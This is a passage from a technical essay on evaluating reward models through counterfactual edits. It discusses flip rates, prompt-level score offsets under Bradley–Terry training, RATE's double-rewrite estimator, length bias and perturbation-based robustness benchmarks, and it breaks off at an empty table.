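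The attribute method did much better on rejected responses, but its instructions also showed GPT-4o the rival response and asked for a version that was better or worse than it. The random rewrites had no direction. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of aiming an edit at a known rival more clearly than the benefit of the 15 attributes.

Many of the successful edits were not minimal. On the two short datasets, the word-level edit distance from the original response averaged 0.65 and 0.61. Since these averages are below 1, the distance must be scaled by length, which suggests that the edits replaced more than half of a typical response. When Jiang, Bewley and colleagues allowed changes only to the words picked out in the first step, they got smaller edits but fewer flips. The share of comparisons with flips for both responses fell from about 0.7 to 0.49 on the harmless set, from 0.80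 to 0.72 on the helpful set, and from 0.33 to 0.28 on HelpSteer2.

Length may not explain the low figure on HelpSteer2, because the datasets also differ in other ways. The HelpSteer2 edits changed a smaller part of each response, with an average distance of 0.31. The researchers also kept only HelpSteer2 pairs in which people had rated one response higher on all five of the dataset's scales, so the rejected responses may have started further behind the chosen ones. The drop comes entirely from edits to the rejected response. Edits to the chosen response caused a flip in 0.83 of comparisons, as often as on the short datasets. If length weakened the effect of every edit, that figure should have fallen too.

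### What a count of flips leaves out

This method uses the model's own scores to determine which edits count as counterfactuals. It has no gold labels for the flips and doesn't check whether people would also change their judgments. That is reasonable for explaining a model's behaviour. Testing whether the model is right would still require someone to label the new comparisons, which Jiang, Bewley and colleagues suggest as future work.

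The semifactual category also hides some errors. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0, the rival scores 1.0, and three edits that should make the chosen response worse change its score to 1.1, 2.0 and 2.6. All three edits are semifactuals, but the first lowers the score sharply, as it should, the second has no effect, and the third raises the score. The researchers acknowledge that their categories don't separate such cases, but a tester can easily do so by recording the change in score.

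The same problem affects comparisons between models. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues calculated how often edits to each attribute caused a flip, and treated this rate as the model's sensitivity to the attribute. For improved rejected responses in HelpSteer2, one of their three reward models had much higher rates than the others on every attribute. Its scores may change more in response to edits of all kinds, or its scores for the original responses may be closer together, so that even a small change causes a flip. We can't tell which from the rates alone. The ranking of attributes by flip rate also depended on which response in the pair they edited. The rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 across models and datasets.

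In one of their examples, the chosen response declines to give out private information about a phone number, and the rejected one tries to find out about its owner. The five edits with the largest effect on one model's score for the chosen response all lowered it, but only two, for sensitivity and informativeness, took it below the rejected response's score. An earlier version of the model, trained on different data, flipped on all of its top five edits, which included assertiveness and appropriateness. The researchers conclude that the newer model has a more trustworthy basis for its preference. The newer model's score changes partly support this, because the privacy-related edit had the largest effect. But whether a model flips on two edits or five depends on how far the rejected response scored below the chosen one.

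The flip rates came from three small reward models, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion. Two models with 8 billion parameters appear only in follow-up checks. In one of these, the researchers inserted "the hell" into 110 replies similar to "What do you mean?" The three small models scored the rude version higher in 51% to 75% of cases, and the two larger ones did so in 30% and 15%. This check doesn't need a separate competing reply, because it compares each edited reply with its own original, and it is clear which should score higher.

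### Changing the prompt instead of the response

A tester can also leave the responses alone and change the prompt. For example, "Cyan, magenta and yellow" correctly answers a question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models, but it becomes wrong if "subtractive" is changed to "additive". This tiny edit restores a gold label because each prompt has an answer that clearly fits it better.

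*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. It was inspired by Gardner's contrast sets, but the researchers found their prompt pairs instead of writing them. They searched four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing, for prompts that a language model represents as similar. They kept pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, since prompts above 0.9 might mean the same thing. Each prompt came with a response that people had preferred.

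Let x₁ and x₂ be the two prompts, and y₁ and y₂ the responses that belong to them. The benchmark has two measures:

response consistency = share of items where r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₁, y₂)

instruction consistency = share of items where r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₂, y₁)

A model shows response consistency when, for a fixed prompt, it scores the right response higher than the other. It shows instruction consistency when it scores a fixed response higher under that response's own prompt than under the other prompt.

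Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, as a reward model on each dataset. On average, these models scored 53.6% for response consistency and 49.4% for instruction consistency, where random guessing would score 50%. People scored 82.8% and 81.7%, but these figures are rough because they come from the majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 items.

The same reward models ranked 75.6% of the ordinary test pairs from the same datasets correctly. But both responses in an ordinary pair answer the same prompt, so a model can probably do well by scoring general quality with little regard to the prompt. Fine-tuning on examples in the contrast format raised response consistency to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%, while ordinary accuracy rose only to 76.6%. As the researchers say, this isn't a fair comparison with models that had never seen the format.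 But it does show that a reward model can become much better at matching responses to prompts with almost no change in its ordinary accuracy.

### No common scale across prompts

Shen and colleagues expected instruction consistency to be the lower of the two, because training teaches a reward model to rank responses and not prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a stronger reason for doubt about this measure. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, set out the argument. Take any reward model r and add a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

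r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, the margin is

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The added number cancels, as it does when every score rises by the same amount, so the training loss stays the same too. Training therefore has no way to prefer r to r′, even if c(x) is 0 for one prompt and 50 for the next. For one response under two prompts, it doesn't cancel:

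r′(x₁, y₁) − r′(x₂, y₁) = r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₁) + c(x₁) − c(x₂)

The result of the instruction test depends on the last two terms, which the training data never determined. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to the two answers about colours:

| Response | Subtractive prompt | Additive prompt | Additive prompt with 2 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan, magenta and yellow | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Red, green and blue | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

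With the scores in the first two columns, the model passes every comparison, because the right answer wins under each prompt and each answer scores higher under its own prompt. Adding 2 to both scores under the additive prompt doesn't change which answer wins under either prompt. But "cyan, magenta and yellow" now scores 2.5 under the wrong prompt and 1.5 under the right one, so the model fails one of its two instruction comparisons.

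If the offsets are large enough, the prompt with the larger offset gets the higher score for both responses. One comparison then passes and the other fails, so instruction consistency is 50% however well the model ranks responses. The 49.4% in Contrast Instructions could therefore come from a model that ignores the prompt or from one that ranks responses perfectly but has arbitrary offsets. Offsets don't affect response consistency, so the 53.6% on that measure is better evidence that those models matched prompts and responses badly.

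Adding the two instruction margins cancels the offsets. In the colour example, the sum is 1.0 + 1.4 = 2.4 before the shift and −1.0 + 3.4 = 2.4 after it. The two margins between responses, 1.2 under each prompt, also sum to 2.4, because both sums use the same four scores with the same signs. Once the offsets are removed, the instruction test therefore adds no information to the response comparisons.

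*Poolwise* lists uses of reward scores that such offsets affect, including keeping the best-scoring 30% of a dataset that covers many prompts and accepting every response above a fixed score. Pairwise comparisons and best-of-n sampling are unaffected because they stay within one prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), which changes the demographic context of prompts, notes that the offsets also cancel when training normalises rewards within a group of responses to one prompt.

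The algebra shows what Bradley–Terry training leaves open, but not what a network will learn. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that 34% to 64% of the variation in their scores on HelpSteer2 was between prompts. For human helpfulness ratings of the same responses, the share was about zero, so differences in quality between prompts can't explain most of the between-prompt variation in the models' scores. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses on half of HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. This is a problem for defining a flip as a drop below some fixed score, which would avoid having to choose a rival.

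Comparing scores across prompts can still be informative. On HelpSteer, where people's ratings vary between prompts, the top-scoring 30% of responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers estimated each prompt's average score from separate responses and subtracted it. This lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points without changing the ranking within any prompt. So the part of the score that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined can carry useful information about quality. The drop was largest for two models trained on pairs, although three of the six models were trained on ratings of single responses, which does penalise scores that are too high or too low for a whole prompt.

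Offsets may also affect Contrast Instructions less than the algebra allows, because its prompts are similar and a network is likely to give similar prompts similar offsets. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded prompts without changing the task, scores moved very little compared with their overall variation. This makes arbitrary offsets a less convincing explanation for the 2023 models' poor results.

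### Later reward models

Reward models from 2024 onwards do much better when the wrong prompt is unrelated to the response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored HelpSteer responses under their own prompts and under four random ones, using 13 reward models and language-model judges with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The response's own prompt gave the highest score in 86% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They also trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on HelpSteer2. Models trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss ranked the right prompt first in 87% to 92% of cases, and models trained to predict ratings did so in 95% to 97%. Training on pairs seems to weaken the link between scores under different prompts but not remove it.

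Random prompts are an easy test, though, and they change far more than a minimal edit would. The researchers also tried prompts close to the original, including broader questions and narrower ones that covered only part of it. Six reward models scored the response higher with the original prompt than with the broader one in 90% to 95% of cases, but higher than with the narrower one in only 69% to 79%. The lower figures may not reflect mistakes. A good answer to a whole question usually answers part of it as well, so it isn't obvious that the narrower prompt should give a lower score, and a small edit to a prompt can leave the gold label as uncertain as a small edit to a response can.

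Like response consistency, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares responses only within a prompt, so it doesn't need a common scale across prompts. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles and then four prompts, each of which makes a different response the most suitable. When the task is to define armed robbery, a prompt asking for a precise legal definition calls for a terse, formal response, while one asking for an explanation to use in a teen safety workshop calls for a longer, casual one. The same response should therefore win under one prompt and lose under another. Other language models checked the items' quality, and people inspected a random 20%.

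The table compares results for three of the reward models that appear in both studies:

| Reward model | Own prompt beats four random prompts | Own prompt beats a broader question | Own prompt beats a narrower question | Suitable response beats a rival (RMGAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 95% | 77% | 70.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 90% | 79% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 94% | 77% | 62.7% |

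The 70.0% in the last column is the best result among the 24 model configurations that Zhou and Li tested, which included a judge with 685 billion parameters. These models almost always detect when a response belongs to an unrelated prompt. They are much less reliable when every response addresses the task and the prompt determines only which style is suitable.

The result also depends on how many responses are compared. When the suitable response had to rank above all three others, the best result was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Rankings can also change when the prompt's meaning stays the same. Zhou and Li wrote each prompt in three ways with the same meaning, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four responses in the same order all three times in only 58% of cases. A tester therefore needs to know how many flips rewording alone causes before attributing a flip to a change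 in meaning.

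## When one edit changes many qualities at once

An edit meant to change one quality can change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to edit a film review so that it no longer began with a vowel, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o changed the opening from "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" to "Great to see some of my favorite stars", correcting the spelling as well. A reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but removing the initial vowel almost certainly didn't cause the increase.

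Contrast sets for film reviews still work fairly well when an edit changes more than the intended quality. The gold label applies to the whole edited review, so a classifier that labels a positive review negative is wrong whatever else the editor changed. But people testing a reward model usually want to know how much one quality affects the score, and every other change in the edit could also explain a difference in score.

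### Accidental and inherent changes

The corrected spelling was avoidable, since a more careful rewriter could have replaced the first word and kept the typos. Other off-target changes are inherent in the quality being edited. A more helpful answer usually contains more information, and therefore more words. A rewriter can't make an answer more helpful while keeping its content, length and wording all the same.

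*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) similarly splits the quality that an evaluator perceives into desirability, which covers qualities such as consistency and toxicity and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which generally grows with length. An edit can improve consistency without changing a response's length, but adding information usually makes the response longer.

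Better rewriters or a statistical correction can in principle remove accidental changes. Removing the inherent ones would mean testing a different quality.

Researchers disagree about which changes an ideal edit should include. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020), the question is how the response time for a complaint would change if the complaint were polite and its topic, sentiment and other properties stayed fixed. Reber and colleagues also want everything else to stay fixed. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the ideal edit changes one attribute and lets other features change as a result. When making an answer more helpful also makes it longer, the extra length is an error under the first two definitions but part of the effect under the third.

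Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, distinguish an attribute's isolated effect from its natural effect, which also includes the influence of other attributes that tend to accompany it. Optimism, for example, often occurs with positive emotion. They study the natural effect because the effect of optimism without positive emotion is hard to interpret. But the natural effect depends on the collection of texts and doesn't separate attributes that inherently go together from those that occur together by accident. If only the reviews that begin with a vowel contain typos, the natural effect of an initial vowel includes the effect of the typos.

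In practice, which changes count as off-target depends largely on the instruction given to the rewriter. Reber and colleagues compare "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" with a version that also asks for additional relevant information or clarification. Under the longer instruction, new information is part of the attribute, so a tester can't treat it as an off-target change.

### Group averages and single rewrites

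Suppose that each response either has an attribute or lacks it. Let y(1) and y(0) be two versions of the same response that differ only in that attribute. Reber and colleagues want to estimate the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

In words, it is the average change in the reward score if every response gained the attribute and nothing else changed. This is difficult to measure because a dataset contains only one version of each response, with or without the attribute.

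The simplest estimate is the average score of responses with the attribute minus the average score of those without it. This fails when the two groups also differ in other ways. Reber and colleagues created such a case on purpose by adding typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The table shows two of the reviews, with typos in 30% of the words of the first:

| Original review | Score | After one rewrite | After a second rewrite |
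|---|---|---|---|
| Begins "It wsa great" (vowel, typos) | −7.6 | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| Begins "My girlfriend" (consonant, no added typos) | −5.2 | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

Starting with a vowel should have almost no effect on the score. Comparing the two originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, which is the effect of the typos plus the effect of any other differences between the reviews.

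Comparing each review with its own rewrite removes the differences between reviews. The estimate is always the score with the attribute minus the score without it:

first review: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

second review: −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0

The average is −1.0, which is closer to zero but still wrong because the rewrite of the first review has better spelling than the original.

Let ε be the amount by which off-target changes raise the score of a rewrite. If the original has the attribute, the rewrite lacks it, so the comparison gives the true effect minus ε; if the original lacks the attribute, the comparison gives the true effect plus ε. The errors would cancel out if there were equal numbers of both kinds of original and the average ε were the same for each. Here they don't, because ε is about 2.0 for the review with typos and about 0 for the other. A single rewrite can therefore give a good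 estimate on one dataset and a bad one on another, even with the same rewriter and reward model.

### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It leaves the original's score out of the comparison. GPT-4o rewrites the response to reverse the attribute, then rewrites the result to reverse it back, and RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. The difference for each response is

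r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it lacks the attribute

Averaging these differences over all responses gives the estimate. For the two reviews,

first review: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

second review: −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1

and the average is −0.05.

The correction works because GPT-4o has now edited both sides of the comparison. If ε₁ is the error in the version with the attribute and ε₀ the error in the version without it, each difference equals the true effect plus ε₁ − ε₀. In the first review, both errors are about 2.0, the value of the corrected spelling, so they cancel. The second review has a different kind of error. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" so that the phrase began with a vowel, and then to "My ex-girlfriend". The breakup is an off-target change, but it is present in both rewrites.

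RATE can also average over only the responses that had the attribute, which measures the effect of removing it, or only those that lacked it, which measures the effect of adding it. Reber and colleagues found that these two effects could differ substantially, so a tester should decide in advance which one matters. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them only about $60.

### Tests with a known answer

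In the full typo experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the percentage of misspelled words in the reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model was FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, and the prompt was "Write a movie review: ". As the percentage rose, both the group comparison and the single rewrite gave increasingly negative estimates, as if initial vowels lowered the reward. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

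This is close to an ideal case for RATE, since GPT-4o corrects nearly all typos whichever way it changes the first letter. In the second experiment, the rewriter had a less mechanical task. The "reward model" was DistilBERT, a small classifier that scores how positive a text is, and the attribute was length, which should hardly affect that score. Reber and colleagues selected about 9,000 film reviews so that length and sentiment became more closely related with each selection. In the first selection, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

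As the correlation grew, the group comparison attributed more of sentiment's effect to length. Both rewrite methods gave estimates near zero throughout, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's didn't. Most of the improvement in this experiment came from comparing each review with a version of itself, and the second rewrite added a modest further improvement.

A third experiment used answers from HelpSteer and the reward model ArmoRM. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, but it shouldn't change just because helpful answers in the sample become more complex. The group estimate grew with the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, while the rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, with RATE's changing the least. This shows that RATE resists one kind of distortion in the data, but its helpfulness estimate could still be wrong. For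 example, a rewriter could make the helpful versions longer in every sample, which would produce an equally constant error.

### How much reward models favour length

Many researchers have reported that reward models give longer responses higher scores. When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, they found that length had a much smaller effect than the group comparison suggested. The estimated effects of complexity and helpfulness also shrank, while the effect of sentiment grew. They concluded that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. The RATE estimates suggest that this model's improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and that the model may now penalise complexity.

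Some of their published examples show how the shrinkage happens. For eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written by Reddit users, they print the ArmoRM scores of the original and both rewrites. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by an average of 0.019. Under RATE it scores higher only five times, and the average difference is 0.002. One answer starts in lower case with "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". When GPT-4o lengthened this answer, it also tidied the text, and the score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. Shortening the tidied version lowered the score only to 0.147, so most of the apparent reward for length remained after the extra length was removed.

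However, the rewrites may also differ less in length than the long and short answers in the original data. One of the eight is a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives. After GPT-4o lengthened it and then shortened it, the "shorter" version still explained that the drives suit compact devices, which the opening of the original didn't mention. If this is common, part of the shrinkage comes from testing a smaller change in length.

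*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later used RATE's double rewrite and still found a moderate preference for length. The models tested favoured the more verbose response 60.1% of the time, where indifference would give 50%. But the paper's example of a verbose rewrite changes content and vocabulary as well as length. In the base response, exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and turns stronger muscles into "muscular fortification". The extra information might make a model more likely to choose it, while the jargon might make that less likely.

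Human judgements of the same pairs help with part of this problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. People and the model judge the same responses, including any off-target changes, so a disagreement with the majority counts as a model error whatever caused it, as long as the majority view is reliable. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The size of a preference alone was a poor guide to whether it was wrong. Models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time, but reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of those comparisons, because people usually preferred the structured version too. However, the human judgements don't show which of the changes in a pair the model responded to.

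### When rewrite errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. Let w be the attribute, z the qualities the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and e the qualities it may change by mistake, such as spelling.

1. The errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The qualities e in a rewritten text follow the same distribution whether the rewriter has added the attribute or removed it.
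2. The errors add to the reward without interacting with anything else in the response: r(x, y) = f(x, w, z) + g(x, e).

The average of g is then the same for both rewrites, so it cancels and leaves f(x, 1, z) − f(x, 0, z). This is the true effect, because the two ideal versions of a response also share the same e. Reber and colleagues use these conditions to prove that the method can work, and don't claim that real rewriters always meet them.

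A rewriter that lengthens responses only when it makes them more helpful violates the first assumption. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for the extra length, and that the rewriter leaves the length alone when it makes a response less helpful:

| Original response | Original score | After one rewrite | After a second rewrite | RATE's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, short | 1.0 | 2.3 (helpful, long) | 1.8 (unhelpful, long) | 0.5 |
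| Helpful, short | 1.5 | 1.0 (unhelpful, short) | 2.3 (helpful, long) | 1.3 |

The true effect is 0.5, but RATE's average is 0.9. Single rewrites of the same responses give 1.3 and 0.5, which also average 0.9, so the second rewrite doesn't improve the estimate. If the rewriter cut as much text when making a response less helpful as it adds when making one more helpful, RATE would give 1.3 for both responses.

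Whether 1.3 is an error depends on what the added text contains. If the text is padding, the change is accidental and the correct answer is 0.5. If it is the explanation that made the response more helpful, the change is inherent, and 1.3 is a fair estimate of what the reward model gives for a more helpful response of that kind. RATE can't distinguish the two cases because the scores are the same in both.

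Real rewrites also contain errors that occur in only one direction. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make positive responses from HH-RLHF conversations negative. One response listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do, and the negative version listed what it is "unable to" do. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the response positive again. Under RATE, the difference of 0.070 counts as the effect of sentiment, but the negative version also reversed the factual claim. Another rewrite changed vegetables from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices".

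The degree example also shows a weakness in a check that Reber and colleagues recommend, which compares the scores of the originals with the scores after two rewrites. If each rewrite had changed only the target attribute, the two sets of scores should match. On HH-RLHF they didn't, which reveals off-target changes. But matching scores wouldn't rule out such changes, because the second rewrite can undo an off-target change along with the intended one. The degree response, for example, returned almost exactly to its original score.

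A small edit reversed that claim, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of how many qualities have changed. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) make a related point with a text-based game in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. In one scene, option 2 means hiding from a bear, and in another it means facing a lion. Keeping the text "2" constant across both scenes would therefore reverse the player's behaviour. The researchers instead hold the meaning constant, such as whether an action is cautious, and let the words vary. For a rewriter, this would mean listing the claims and qualities to preserve, which is harder than limiting the number of changed words.

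The second assumption fails if an error matters more in one kind of response than in another. Suppose a reward model penalises typos heavily in formal writing but hardly at all in casual writing:

| | With typos | Without typos |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Casual | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If the original responses contain typos, making them formal without correcting the spelling changes the score by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If the rewriter always corrects typos, RATE estimates the change as 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. The errors are identical in both directions, so the first assumption holds, yet the estimate has the wrong sign. RATE has correctly measured the effect of formality in well-spelled text, but all the original responses contain typos.

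The proof also assumes that each rewrite replaces old errors rather than adding to them. If every rewrite instead adds polish worth 0.3, the second rewrite has twice as much added polish as the first. RATE then overestimates the effect by 0.3 for originals that had the attribute and underestimates it by 0.3 for those that lacked it. In a balanced dataset, the overestimates and underestimates cancel in the overall average, but the separate estimates for adding and removing the attribute are both wrong.

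Some attributes don't suit rewriting at all. In one example, GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the question described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading examples, and acknowledge that rewrite quality is subjective and has no ground truth.

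### Other safeguards

Using several rewriters protects against the habits of any one of them. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use three from different companies and look for effects that appear with all of them. But such an effect could still come from a habit that all three share, such as correcting mistakes, or from a change that is inherent in the attribute. Wang and colleagues usually compare the rewrite with the untouched original, so any shared habit that raises scores makes the attribute look more valuable. They tell the rewriters to leave existing mistakes in place, but acknowledge that they can't guarantee a complete separation between the attribute and other qualities.

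Language models can also grade the edits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two models score each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it changes the target and preserves the rest, and includes untargeted edits as a control. One of the graders, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the edits, so it may overlook changes that it would rate as improvements. The grades also don't directly measure how an edit affects the reward. A grader may rate a small formatting change as harmless when the reward model is very sensitive to it.

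In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) try to reduce shared biases in panels of language-model judges. They edit features such as verbosity or formatting, try to keep the quality constant, and measure how the judges' scores change. They discard edits that fail automatic checks. In an edit for concision, the rewriter has to preserve the original claims, sentiment and numbers. A program can easily check that the numbers are still there, but checking that an explanation is still as clear is harder.

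In their model, a judge's score is the sum of the effect of quality, the effect of surface features, and noise. Subtracting the original answer's score from the edited answer's score cancels the effect of quality, provided that the edit didn't change the quality. If the edit made the answer worse, the difference also includes a justified drop in score, which the method would treat as a bias to suppress. The edits were still good enough for the method to beat the best existing way of combining the judges on most of the 12 datasets, with 26.8% less error on one of them.

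Another safeguard is to measure, as a baseline, how much the output changes after a harmless edit of similar size. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the gender result alone was not evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender. They also reanalysed a study that had reported effects of patients' demographics and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant against the baseline. The method still detected gender bias in a task that matched biographies to occupations.

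A paraphrase baseline shows whether changing a quality affects a reward model's score more than rewording does. It doesn't account for unintended changes that come with the edit but not with the paraphrase. For example, if making an answer more helpful also makes it longer, paraphrasing a similar share of its words doesn't control for the added length.

### Text as a treatment

A drug trial can give every patient the same pill, but a text can express the same attribute in many ways, and each may have a different effect. In causal inference, Yang and colleagues call every edit that changes such an attribute a compound treatment, because it combines the attribute with the particular words that convey it. Helpfulness therefore has no single effect on the score until someone specifies how the text becomes more helpful.

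They list three standard remedies. A tester can define the edit so narrowly that the remaining variation doesn't matter, show that the effect is stable across versions of the edit, or find conditions under which an average over the versions is meaningful. Giving more precise instructions is an example of the first remedy, and using multiple rewriters is an example of the second. RATE fits the third, since it averages over whatever rewrites GPT-4o produces and relies on assumptions about their errors. Yang and colleagues also take the third approach, and note that their tests measure the average effect of particular wordings rather than the effect of the underlying variable.

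Even calling a text "helpful" simplifies it. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) argues that nearly all causal claims about text depend on this kind of summary, which reduces thousands of possible differences to a few variables. Differences that the summary omits can still affect the result.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, show what follows when researchers estimate an isolated effect from existing texts, without rewriting them. Let a be 1 if a text has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and let c be a description of everything else in it. The isolated effect is the average difference in the outcome between a = 1 and a = 0 when c has the same distribution in both cases. Estimating it requires overlap:

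0 < P(a = 1 | c) < 1

For every description of the rest of the text, the attribute must have some chance of being present and some chance of being absent. The method gives more weight to rare combinations of attribute and description. If only 1% of texts with a given description lack the attribute, each of those texts counts 100 times.

A more detailed description of the rest of the text is less likely to omit something that affects the outcome, but it also makes the attribute easier to predict, so overlap gets worse and a few texts dominate the estimate. Lin and colleagues tested this on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where a clinical trial supplied the true difference between the drugs. One detailed numerical representation of the posts had much worse overlap than the others. Reducing it to 200 dimensions improved the overlap and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence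 interval. The uncertainty was still large, as the 95% interval of every isolated estimate included both the trial's result and zero.

Rewriting can create combinations that a dataset lacks. If every review that begins with a vowel is full of typos, a rewriter can correct the spelling in one of them. But no rewriter can make an answer more informative while keeping its information the same. If c includes the information in the answer, overlap fails completely. If c leaves it out, the estimated effect includes the effect of the information.

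## Tests that expect no change or a change in one direction

CheckList's invariance and directional tests can use an edited response even when nobody can give it a new gold label. They rely on weaker assumptions instead. An invariance test assumes that people would be indifferent to the edit. A directional test assumes only that we know whether the edit makes the response better or worse overall. For example, if an editor puts a wrong date into an answer and also corrects a typo, the answer is still worse than before.

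### Comparing a score change with a human penalty

Researchers faced this problem earlier with automatic metrics for generated text such as translations and summaries. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) presents 34 templates for edits that target 18 criteria, including fluency and factual correctness, and uses them to examine 25 metrics across six tasks. One template changes names, turning "Cameron is the director of Titanic" into "Kate is the director of Titanic". A few templates, such as replacing "2 hours" with "two hours", should not change a metric's score.

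Let h be the score a person would give and f the metric's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is

deviation = [h(edited) − h(original)] − [f(edited) − f(original)]

Suppose an added "not" lowers the human score by 0.80 and the metric's score by 0.05. The deviation is −0.80 − (−0.05) = −0.75, so the metric penalises the edit far too little. If an edit leaves the human score unchanged but lowers the metric's score by 0.10, the deviation is 0 − (−0.10) = +0.10.

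Three metrics that use language models, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, were among the best at matching human ratings of ordinary texts. Yet in translation, their scores fell much less than the human scores when an edit added a negation or changed a name or number. In dialogue, no metric's score changed as it should have when an edit replaced the reply with something like "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" The usual check, correlation with human ratings, had not revealed these failures.

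The human ratings in the formula are coarse. Fifteen annotators rated how much each template alters a sentence, on a scale from 0 to 10, and every sentence edited with that template received the same average penalty, even though a template can change some sentences far more than others. Dropping words turns "I was being followed" into "I followed", which reverses who was following whom, while dropping a filler word from another sentence may change almost nothing.

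The formula also assumes that a fall of 0.1 means the same on both scales. Reward scores have no fixed range, so they can't be compared this way directly. A tester could instead compare the predicted and actual shares of people who prefer the original, but that takes a large panel for every edit. Later tests of reward models mostly check only the ranking or the direction of the change.

### Edits that should preserve a ranking

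*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each prompt in RewardBench comes with a chosen response and a worse, rejected one. Some transformations use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate natural variation, including paraphrases and typos. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

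Requiring equal scores before and after an edit would be too strict. A response inside quotation marks has the same meaning but arguably a worse style, which could justify a lower score. Wu and colleagues therefore usually transform both responses and require only that their order stays the same. For a transformed prompt x̃, chosen response ỹ₁ and rejected response ỹ₂,

r(x̃, ỹ₁) > r(x̃, ỹ₂) exactly when r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂)

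This assumes only that an edit doesn't change which response is better, rather than that it has no effect on quality. The robustness score is the reward model's accuracy on the original pairs minus its accuracy on the transformed pairs.

The results for one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, show how much depends on the edit:

| Transformation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
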